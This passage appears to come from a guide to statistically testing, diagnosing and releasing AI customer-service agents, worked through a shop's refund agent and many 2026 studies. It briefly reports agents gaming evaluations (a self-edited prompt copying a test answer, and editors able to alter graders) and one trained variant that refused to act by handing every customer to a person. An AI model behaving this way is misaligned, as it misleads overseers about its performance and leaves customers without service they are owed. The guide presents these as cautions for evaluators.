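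Which kind of noise matters depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, estimates two kinds of accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a wider population of similar ones. More trials of the shop's 30 regression tasks will show whether a change has hurt performance on them, but predicting how the agent will treat customers requires more tasks.

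### The margin around one score

With one trial per task, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where *p* is the pass rate and *N* is the number of tasks. For a score of 90% on 50 tasks, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about ±8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 82% and 98%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 79% to 96%.

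In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) builds this interval into an open-source tool for checking whether an agent has got worse. An agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team knows to collect more evidence. With a required rate of 85%, 45 passes in 50 trials are inconclusive, and so are 90 in 100. With 180 in 200, the bottom of the interval is just above 85% and the agent passes. The score is 90% in all three cases, so a team that looked only at the score could have accepted the agent after 50 trials.

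Repeated trials can make a test look larger than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with three trials on each of five tasks. The author averaged each task's three trials, which left five observations to compare, not 15. Similarly, if most of the refund tasks always pass or always fail, the shop's 150 normal trials give little more information than 30 would.

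Very small tests can be almost uninformative. In *AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026), an agent that suggests substitutes for out-of-stock products had an 83.3% success rate over three runs, with a 95% interval from 0% to 100%.

### Estimating pass^k

The shop also needs repeated trials to estimate pass^k with the formula from the first section, C(c, k) / C(n, k) for *c* successes in *n* trials.

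Suppose the agent passes 9 of 10 trials of a gift-card task. Ten trials form 252 groups of five, and 126 of those leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. It would have been 100% with no failures and 22% with two. One trial can move the estimate for a task by 50 points, so the shop should rely on the average over many tasks. To estimate pass^*k*, it also needs more than *k* trials of each task, because with exactly *k* the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

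### When no trial fails

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At 1,000 requests a day, that still allows up to ten failures a day on average.

The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of trials, all without a failure. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 requests therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing that it happens less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. This is why the shop's limit on payments to a stranger's card also requires a block in the tool's code.

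The trials have to be independent, and repeating each of 30 tasks ten times doesn't give 300 independent trials. An agent like A could pass all 300 trials and still fail every request of a kind the suite leaves out. Passing all 30 tasks shows only that the agent fails on less than about 10% of the kinds of request they were drawn from. To get the 1% limit, the shop would need 300 different requests sampled from those it actually receives.

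Some statistical software doesn't show this uncertainty. Madiraju and Madiraju also report a 95% interval from 100% to 100% for agents that succeeded in every run. They used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, and resampling only successes can only produce successes. If three independent runs all succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%.

### Detecting a small fall

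To compare two versions, the shop has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to detect a real fall. The chance of detecting a real fall is called power. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, each version needs this many independent trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.113) / 0.0009, or about 1,770.

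| Fall in pass rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 |
| 97% to 94% | about 750 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Bhardwaj's formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because it tests only for falls, which reduces the number of trials from 1,770 to about 1,400.

Whether the test is worth its cost depends on how much a missed fall would cost. At the shop's limit of 30 cents per request, 1,770 trials of each version cost up to $1,060, plus the simulated customers and the grading. By the shop's earlier estimates, each request that fails instead of succeeding costs it $64. If real requests suffered the same 3-point fall, a shop with 1,000 requests a day would have 30 more failures, costing $1,920 a day. Preventing one day of those losses would cover the cost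 of the test. A shop with 20 requests a day would take four weeks to lose $1,060, so it might reasonably settle for a test that detects only larger falls.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

The figure of 1,770 assumes that each version gets its own tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, a hard task counts against both, and the shop can look at where their results differ. Suppose one trial per task gives these results:

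| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 85% of tasks | 5% |
| Old version fails | 2% | 8% |

The old version passes 90% and the new one 87%, as before. But the variance of the difference is now 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03², or 0.069, compared with 0.203 for separate sets of tasks. The shop therefore needs about 600 tasks instead of 1,770.

The saving depends on how similar the two versions are. Wang's rule of thumb, derived from comparisons of many pairs of models, is that pairing roughly halves the variance, which would bring the number down to about 890. Pairing wouldn't help for two agents like B, whose failures are pure chance, because one version's result on a task couldn't be used to predict the other's.

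Once pairing has removed most of the differences in task difficulty, much of the remaining noise comes from individual trials, and repeating them becomes worthwhile. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest statistically significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one trial | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, many trials averaged | 8 points |
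| Paired comparison, one trial | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, many trials averaged | 2–4 points |

These are the smallest measured differences that would count as significant. A true difference must be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Even when two agents run the same tasks, detecting a small difference between them takes many trials. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes nine full runs of each agent, or 4,500 trials per agent, and that a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each. These figures account only for noise between runs, so this many runs can show whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not whether it is better at software repair in general.

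Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not correct for groups of related questions. Ten variations on the cracked kettle are likely to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. The shop can treat each group of variations as one task when it calculates the margin.

### Checking the results too often

The 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the shop looks at the results once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If it checks after every batch and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) calls this habit a form of p-hacking, a major cause of scientific findings that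 other researchers can't reproduce.

Testing many tasks separately has a similar effect. If the shop tests each of 30 tasks at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value. With 30 tasks, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/30, or 0.0017, the next smallest below 0.05/29, and so on.

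Statisticians have also developed tests that allow a check after every trial, and these can be understood as bets. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If the agent still passes 90% of trials, the stake stays at $1 on average and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The shop can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm at $20 while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

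*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the tester doesn't have to plan when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to testers who choose their next cases based on earlier results. The shop could then follow up a suspicious gift-card failure with more gift-card tasks and still have a valid test.

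### AgentAssay's savings

Bhardwaj saves trials by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an older version of this bet that can also stop early when the agent is doing well. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a fall to 80%, the test raises an alarm when the stake reaches $18. The agent passes when the stake drops to about 10.5 cents, and 20 successful runs in a row are enough to bring it that low.

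The test takes about 54 trials on average if the true pass rate is 80% or 90%, and up to about 80 if the rate is between the two. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100 against the same standard, so stopping early saves roughly half the trials when the true rate is 80% or 90%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of 34 trials for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the paper's own formula gives 54.

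*AgentAssay* claims larger savings from experiments with models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks:

| Method | Trials per check | Saving | Reported detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored transcripts | 0 | 100% | 94% |

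The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time because every trial passed, and an unbroken run of passes is the quickest way to clear an agent. An agent close to the required rate would need more trials, so the shop shouldn't plan on running 78% fewer.

The reported power is also misleading. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no fall for a pass-or-fail test to detect. A fingerprint describes each run with 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much the run cost. The method raises an alarm if it detects a change in the average fingerprint. An alarm shows that the agent behaves differently, but the difference may be harmless. If a new version of the refund agent reads the policy twice, its fingerprint changes even though every refund is still correct. Fingerprints could help the shop decide which transcripts to read. However, Bhardwaj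 had not yet published tests with deliberately damaged agents, which would show whether the alarms find real faults.

The 100% saving comes from analysing old transcripts, which is useful for checking whether past runs broke a rule. But a new version has no transcripts yet, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires running it, so only the old version's half of the comparison can reuse existing transcripts. The trials were also very short, averaging between 106 and 142 tokens for four of the five models, so they provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps.

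*AgentAssay*'s rule for declaring a regression has another weakness. It requires a statistically significant fall that also measures at least as large as a minimum set by the user. If the minimum is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10, the measured fall will be below 10 about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such regressions however many trials the shop runs. Bhardwaj's sample-size formula is supposed to provide a higher detection rate than that. A shop that wants to catch falls of 10 points should set the minimum well below 10.

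### Running part of a large test suite

A company with a large suite can also save money by running only some of the tasks. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this at Meta with an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours. They took 574 past runs made over 52 days, used the earlier half to work out how to choose questions, and the later half to check how closely the score from a partial run matched the full score.

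Two of the methods they compared, a fixed subset chosen by difficulty and adaptive testing, rely on estimates of how hard each question is. In the simplest model, each run has an ability and each question has a difficulty:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A run has a 50% chance of passing a question when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

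She and Lin chose a subset of 200 questions to use in every later run. They sorted all 519 questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of two or three, and took the question closest to the middle of each group. They weighted each chosen question's result by the size of its group.

Adaptive testing chooses the questions during the run. It starts with a guess at the run's ability and picks the most informative question, which in this model is the one with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%. It then updates the ability estimate and picks again. After 200 questions, the model predicts the other 319 results and combines them with the 200 real ones. The best version estimated several abilities for each run, since an agent may be good at one kind of question and poor at another, and chose questions that reduced the overall uncertainty about those abilities.

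| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 2.65–2.71 points | 1.40–1.43 points |
| Random choice | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |

The team nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets, in sizes from 100 to 400 questions. Adaptive testing must wait for each result before it chooses the next question, while Meta's system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also lets developers compare two versions question by question, as a paired comparison requires. The same subset worked on five other families of agents, with an average error of about 1.5 points for 200 questions. A subset built from one day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of data.

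She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions whose outcomes rarely changed. This was less accurate than the other methods for the same number of questions. It is also a poor way to find regressions, because a question the old version always passed will still count as a pass even if the new version fails it.

The errors in the table are distances from the score of a full run, which is also uncertain. If the agent passes 80% of the 519 questions in a full run, that score estimates its performance on similar questions with a margin of about ±3.4 points. The errors are also averages, so some runs were further off. If the estimates for two versions are each wrong by one point in opposite directions, they can hide a 2-point fall. She and Lin did not measure how many regressions a subset would miss, or how often it would change a release decision.

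A subset that predicts the average score well may also leave out the most important tasks. Almost every version of the refund agent will refuse to pay a stranger's card, so the result of that task would add little information and an adaptive test might never include it. The shop should run its high-severity tasks every time and use a subset only for the rest.

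## Finding causes and changing the agent

A lower test score shows the shop that its refund agent has got worse, but not what to fix. To find that out, the shop can work in rounds:

1. Read the transcripts of failed trials, along with a few successful ones for comparison.
2. Find the first wrong decision in each failed trial.
3. Decide whether the cause lies in the model, the instructions, a tool, the harness or the test.
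4. Make one change that addresses the cause.
5. Rerun the capability suite to see whether the change worked, and the regression suite to see whether it broke anything.

### Finding the first wrong decision

*FALAT* (2026), which describes a method for tracing failures, calls an error decisive if correcting it would have made the final result correct. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong order, refunds $40 on it and tells the customer that the money for the kettle is on its way. Opening the right order would have prevented both the wrong refund and the false reply, so the lookup is the decisive error.

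Reviewers reading the transcript have to judge each decision by what the agent could have known at the time. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026), a report on a food-delivery service agent, gives an example in which a tool returns only "not picked up" and the agent tells the customer that the restaurant is still preparing the food. The correction is to drop the unsupported claim rather than replace it with an order status that appeared only later.

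Tracing a long transcript by hand is slow, but automatic methods can suggest where to look. In tests on teams of agents, the best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of failures but the exact step in only 50.0%. A refund takes only a few steps, so a clerk can check such suggestions quickly.

### Assigning the cause

The same visible mistake can have several causes. If the refund agent pays for the wrong one of a customer's two orders, the shop might find any of these:

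| Cause | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The instructions and tool results were clear, and the error recurs from the same point | Train the model or use a stronger one |
| Instructions | They don't cover customers with several orders | Add the missing rule |
| Tool | The lookup returns only the newest order | Repair the lookup |
| Harness | It dropped the customer's description of the item from the prompt | Keep that message |
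| Test | The answer key names the wrong order | Correct the key and regrade old runs |

The shop can tell these causes apart by replaying the trial from just before the wrong decision and changing one thing at a time. If the agent chooses correctly in 3 of 20 replays with the original lookup result and in 19 of 20 with a complete one, the lookup is the likely cause.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows what can happen without this check. In 45–67% of episodes, agents running on three different models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked again. The harness had left the agent's own question out of the next prompt. When the researchers put it back, the repetition stopped completely in both models they retested. Retraining the models would have been more work, and might have taught them never to repeat a question even when they should. Training later produced the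 same repetition in a model whose prompt included the question, so the researchers couldn't identify the cause from the symptom alone.

Sometimes both the model and a tool are at fault. In a conversation that Jiang and colleagues describe, a customer asked about a new dessert order, and the agent reported on a three-day-old order from another merchant. The customer corrected it, but the next order card still showed the old order. The agent had ignored what the customer said, and the tool that identifies the current order had kept returning the old one. Training the model to work around the tool would not have fixed the tool.

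Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show which edit will work. *DAAF* (2026) describes a system that uses the results of earlier edits to learn which edit to try. On telecom tasks from *τ²-bench* that it hadn't trained on, the system rescued 62.65% of failed runs and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had been going well. At those rates, the edits fix more tasks than they break only if the agent fails more than about 5% of its tasks. If an agent fails on 2%, they would fix about 1.3% of all tasks and break about 3.2%.

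### A fix that creates another failure

Suppose the refund agent passes only 8 of 20 trials of the task in which a customer with separate orders for a kettle and a toaster wants a refund for the toaster. In the failed trials, the agent first goes wrong by opening the kettle order without asking which order the customer means. The instructions don't mention customers with several orders, so the shop adds a line: "Ask which order the customer means, then refund the order they confirm."

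| Task | Original | First fix | Second fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, and the customer means the toaster | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Kettle delivered 31 days ago | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first fix corrects the failure it targeted, but the regression suite reveals a new one. In seven trials with the late kettle, the agent asks which order the customer means, the customer confirms, and the agent pays without checking the date because it is following the new instruction literally. The shop changes the end of the instruction to "then apply the returns policy to that order", and the agent does well on both tasks.

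If 3% of real requests involve an ambiguous order and 6% are for late returns, the first fix would have caused more failures than it prevented. Failures on ambiguous orders would have fallen from 1.8% of all requests to 0.15%, while failures on late returns would have risen from zero to 2.1%.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured this trade-off with a small model that revised its own instructions. The model saw one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and each revision was then tested on 180 questions. In 52% of cases, the revision fixed the question the model had seen. On average, a revision fixed about 10 of the 37 questions the model had originally got wrong but broke about 44 of the 143 it had got right. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, for example because the model ran out of space or dropped the required answer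 format. Many revisions had rewritten the line that controlled length and format. In a second study, the same model couldn't edit that line, and its revisions broke only 5–7% of correct answers. The shop could likewise keep its identity check and reply format in a part of the instructions that routine edits don't touch.

### General improvements with mixed results

Some prompt changes aren't aimed at any particular failure. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added sensible-sounding general rules to the prompts of two small models, and also tried a fuller "improved" prompt. The models had 30 cases of each task. These are the numbers they passed:

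| Model and task | Basic prompt | General rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extracting data | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, answering with citations | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extracting data | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The same general rules raised Qwen's data extraction from 4 cases to 22 but cut its cited answers from 26 to 9. Commey ran each case once, so changes of three or four cases may be chance, but a fall of 17 is too large to be chance. The extraction gains came partly from a weak starting prompt, which often led the models to wrap the data in extra text. Both models are old and small, and current ones may handle extra rules better.

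Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested more capable agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added "skills", reusable written instructions for a kind of work, and compared results on 486 spreadsheet and document tasks. Across three agents and three sets of skills, the agents passed 553 tasks they had previously failed and failed 324 they had previously passed.

Some of those losses would have happened without any skills, because each task ran only once per condition. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 80 tasks among the 392 spreadsheet tasks, then in a second run with no changes it would pass about 20 tasks it had failed before and fail about 20 it had passed. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 18 net gains were statistically significant, all for Claude Code on spreadsheets, where the pass rate rose from 70% to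 81–82%.

The transcripts suggest how skills do harm. Tank and Nama traced 81 losses on questions about US Treasury documents. In 59 of them, a skill's procedure had led the agent to misread the question or use the wrong data. One agent subtracted correctly but started from 949 instead of 549, so it answered 542 instead of 142. In another 14 losses, the agent hadn't opened any skill, but the short skill descriptions in its prompt appeared to have changed its behaviour. A shop that retests only the requests a new instruction is meant for would miss failures like these.

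A single sentence of instruction can cause many new failures. In *Insights Generator* (2026), an automatic editor instructed a spreadsheet agent to write its best estimate when unsure of a value, and the agent's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 newly failed tasks, the agent had filled a cell that should have been empty. Similarly, a refund agent told to always answer customers might start guessing in cases it should hand to a person.

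### Choosing what to change

Better information may help more than a better model. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked a coding agent to find and run published scientific models, for example to predict how RNA folds. They varied five things:

- Information: from no extra help to a full recipe for the task.
- Reasoning: whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps.
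- Checking: how firmly the prompt told the agent to verify its answer.
- Time: 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- Model: three sizes of Qwen3.5.

They tried all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. Information had the largest effect on the three tasks where they could compare the factors. More information also made runs cheaper and the agent's predictions of its own score more accurate. The ranking of factors depends partly on the ranges they chose, because a full recipe helps a lot. The ranking also changed with the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered most and information second.

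Telling the agent to check its work had little effect. The share of runs in which it compared its answer with known results rose from 19% with no instruction to 22% with the strictest one. When the researchers added a tool that scored the agent's answer, that share roughly tripled. The tool used the correct answers, which an agent in real use wouldn't have, but the refund agent could have a weaker version that reads the payment record back after each refund.

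Single runs were a poor guide. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the task in some runs and not in others. Among runs that made a real attempt, differences between combinations explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from repeating the same combination. Averaging five runs raises that share to:

5 × 0.46 / (1 + 4 × 0.46) = 81%

This is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration. Five runs are enough to distinguish configurations that differ as much as theirs did, but detecting a 3-point fall in the refund agent's pass rate takes hundreds of trials.

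Changing one thing at a time makes a result easier to interpret. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an automatic editor added three refinements to a prompt at once, and the score on separate validation tasks fell by 3 points. The score alone wasn't enough to tell which refinement caused the drop, or whether two had helped and the third had lowered the score by more than they raised it.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a simple way to isolate the effect of a fix. The author made two copies of a project as it stood just before the fix, added only the fix to one, and replayed the failure in both. The shop could repeat this after each model upgrade and remove instructions that no longer make a difference.

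Testing changes one at a time can miss effects that depend on how they combine. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, extra time raised the large model's scores but lowered the smaller models' scores. If the shop plans to change both the model and the instructions, it should test the old and new versions of each in all four combinations.

### How Meituan improves its service agent

Jiang and colleagues describe a full cycle of improvement at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's agent handles complaints such as missing items and late deliveries in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong, and can issue refunds. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with CARE-31B, a smaller, self-hosted model.

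It first trained an open model, Gemma 4, on past service conversations. That raised the share of simulated cases it passed from 79.0% to 93.0%, but also raised its rate of confirmed bad cases from 5.59% to 6.42%. Five rounds of improvement followed, each with these stages:

1. Continuous inspection: CARE-31B serves some of the customers, and an outside model screens its conversations around the clock. Suspicious ones get a detailed analysis and an independent review, neither of which reveals which model was serving the customer or how the conversation was rated. A case counts as bad only if the review confirms it.
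2. Attribution: the system decides whether the model, the written policy or prompt, a tool or the harness, the inspection or the infrastructure was at fault. Only the model's own errors become training material, and staff repair the other parts.
3. Repair: the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision. A model writes the smallest correction that the information available at that point would justify, and a separate check has to accept it.
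4. Training: CARE-31B writes a new reply at that point. A frozen copy of it, which also sees the diagnosis and the correction, assigns probabilities to each possible next word. Training moves CARE-31B's own probabilities towards the copy's.
5. Simulation test: the new version handles 559 cases built from the current policy. It passes a case only if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the business records in the right state.
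6. Offline inspection: the inspection process looks for bad cases in those simulated conversations, such as a correct refund with a misleading reply.
7. Online comparison: the new version and GPT-5.4 serve different customers over the same period.
8. Human approval: a person decides whether to release it.

To reach the online comparison, a new version has to score at least as high as the current one on the average of two numbers: simulation accuracy, and 100 minus the bad-case rate.

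| Version | Simulation accuracy | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score | Customer satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
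| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

Over the five rounds, bad cases fell from about 36 in 559 to 11, while GPT-5.4 had about 26. Simulation accuracy rose by only about six cases, which could easily be chance. In the last round, the model passed about six fewer cases but also had about 12 fewer bad ones. That raised the combined score, but a company whose customers care most about getting the refund might not consider it an improvement.

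Customer satisfaction followed the offline scores only loosely. After the first round, the combined score rose by about a point, but the gap in satisfaction widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. However, few customers left ratings in the early periods, and the small leads over GPT-5.4 in the last two rounds aren't statistically significant, so Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the two models satisfy customers about equally. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

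Jiang and colleagues also tried two other ways of training on the last round's corrections. When trained to imitate the corrected replies, the model began calling tools without stopping. When trained to prefer the corrected reply to the faulty one, it handed customers to a person in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. This second version had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version the company released, because an agent that hands over immediately makes few decisions that can go wrong. Anyone comparing only bad-case rates would therefore have chosen it. Jiang and colleagues attribute both failures to training on fixed replies with only a few hundred examples.

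They acknowledge several limits:

- They haven't measured how closely the simulated customers and records match real ones.
- The inspection can miss bad cases, so the true rate may be higher, and they haven't calibrated it against human judgments in the languages the agent serves.
- They don't report how often the attribution is right, and its errors can end up in the training.
- Engineers changed the harness between rounds, so the model's training may not explain all of the improvement. Comparisons with GPT-5.4 in the same period avoid this problem because both models received the changes.
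- They tested each version only on the current policy, not on whether it could still follow an older one.

The process also depends on outside models for inspection, attribution and repair, so CARE-31B doesn't improve by itself.

### Overfitting to the test suite

An agent is overfitted when changes have improved it more on the test tasks than on its actual job. The crudest way to overfit an agent is to put the answers in its prompt. In He's experiment, one revised instruction contained the line "Answer: 11", copied from the question the model had just seen. Overfitting usually happens gradually. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer as they collect narrow rules, each of which helps with a few examples but makes the prompt worse on new ones.

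Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect even if nobody writes a bad rule. Suppose the shop tries ten versions of the refund agent, and each has a 90% chance of passing any task. On a suite of 50 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 96% on average. The extra 6 points are luck and will disappear on new tasks. CARE-31B's final figures may include some of this luck, because Jiang and colleagues compared four training settings on the same 559 cases and released the one with the highest combined score.

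The usual protection is to hold some tasks out. With 200 tasks, the shop could use 100 to find and fix failures, 50 to choose between versions, and 50 only for a final check before release. All variations on the cracked kettle should go into the same group. Otherwise, the agent could pass a held-out task because someone wrote a rule for a nearly identical one.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) strictly separated the tasks used to choose a prompt from those used to test it. An automatic method chose the agent's prompt using 24 tasks, and the researchers then tested that prompt on 500 others that shared no topic with the first set. The new prompt scored 0.079 higher than the original on the 500 tasks, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. The 24 tasks were too few to show which aspects of the agent's work had improved.

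A held-out task is no longer a fair test once someone reads its failed transcript and changes the agent because of it. The task then belongs with the first 100, and the shop needs a new one to replace it in the final group. Recent customer requests are a good source, because nobody could have tuned the agent to them. Held-out tasks use the same simulated customers and graders as the rest of the suite, so testing on them can't reveal that the customers are unrealistic or the graders are wrong.

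### Hand-tuning and automatic optimisation

At the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, experts in each area of customer service revise the agents' prompts by hand. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank splits each prompt into parts, such as instructions, procedures and tool descriptions, and keeps a separate version history for each. This lets an expert change one part and test it. A new version must do well on real or simulated conversations before the bank tests it against the old one with customers. For questions about card delivery, the agent's customer-recommendation score rose by 37 points over earlier versions, and the share of requests resolved without a person rose by 29 points. Those gains come from the whole process, so they don't show how much revising the prompts by hand contributed.

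The bank does automatically optimise the prompts of its model graders, using a method called GEPA. A model reads failures, proposes new wording and keeps the versions that score well. This approach suits graders because experts can label a fixed set of conversations, and GEPA can then look for wording that reproduces their verdicts.

Mullen and Gunderman suggest a similar loop for agents, in which a model edits the prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for regressions. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) gives its automatic editor rules that would also work for a human editor: make small edits, save each version before changing it, and, with fewer than 100 cases, treat differences of under about 5 points as possible noise. That threshold is too low for a 30-task suite, where 5 points is one or two tasks.

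The procedure for revising an agent's instructions may matter less than whether there is a clear fault to fix. In an experiment by He, a small model received instructions with a deliberate error, a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. GEPA and two simpler automatic methods all removed the rule, and accuracy on held-out questions rose by 13 to 15 points. When the instructions had no planted error, none of the three methods changed accuracy by more than a point on average. The experiment used only one small model and didn't test editing by hand.

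He also analysed 145 changes that an older self-editing coding agent had made in response to specific failures. The changes fixed the targeted failure 8.3% of the time and other failures 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that the diagnosis had guided the repair. The agent's scores still rose over many rounds, and He's simulations show that keeping the best of many undirected changes could have produced that rise. An automatic method that relies on such selection needs a large, accurate test suite and many trials.

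The shop should probably start by changing the agent by hand. Its transcripts are short, its clerks know the policy, and a fault such as a missing rule about multiple orders is easy to see. Each of He's GEPA runs had a budget of 2,880 test attempts, which could cost the shop up to $864 at its limit of 30 cents per request. That could be worth paying once the obvious faults are gone and the suite has a few hundred tasks. The automatic editor should have no access to the graders, the held-out tasks or the $100 limit in the refund tool, because changing any of them could raise the score without improving the agent.

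## Release gates and staged exposure

Once a changed refund agent has passed its held-out tasks, the shop can introduce it in stages, each exposing more people to its mistakes. A release gate is a stated condition that a new version must meet before it moves to the next stage. In a shadow run, the new version processes real requests while the shop records its output without acting on it. In a canary, it serves a small share of customers, and the shop has a rule for withdrawing it.

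| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline suite | Known failures, over as many trials as the shop can afford | Failures that nobody wrote a task for | A program that applies a fixed rule |
| Internal use | Odd behaviour in long or unusual conversations | How people who don't know the agent will use it | Any employee who tries the agent |
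| Shadow run | Errors on real messages and real records | How customers respond, and what follows from the agent's actions | The manager of the refund team |
| Canary | Common failures with real customers and real payments | Small changes in rare failures | An automatic limit, or the clerk on duty |
| Full traffic | Rare failures and slow changes | How the old version would have done in the same week | The clerk on duty |

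In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) writes that a canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. The last column applies that advice to every stage. The developers who built a version shouldn't be the only people who can stop it, because they will usually want it released.

### What the early stages add

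Commey points out that offline tests catch the failures a team already knows about, while live use reveals new ones. The agent may also behave slightly differently in offline tests than it does for customers. To save money, companies often have a model process many requests in one batch, and the batch size can change how the model's arithmetic is rounded. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran a small model on prompts one at a time and then in batches of 50, and its top choice of next token changed on 1% of the prompts. The shop should therefore run some of its final tests under a normal day's load.

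*Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in a five-stage process for companies that run models on their own machines. Just before production, the team runs the complete system with real agents and tools, and compares its success on benchmark tasks with the previous version's. The team also checks whether the system can handle the load when agents and people compete for capacity. If it can't, they go back to an earlier stage and change the hardware or configuration.

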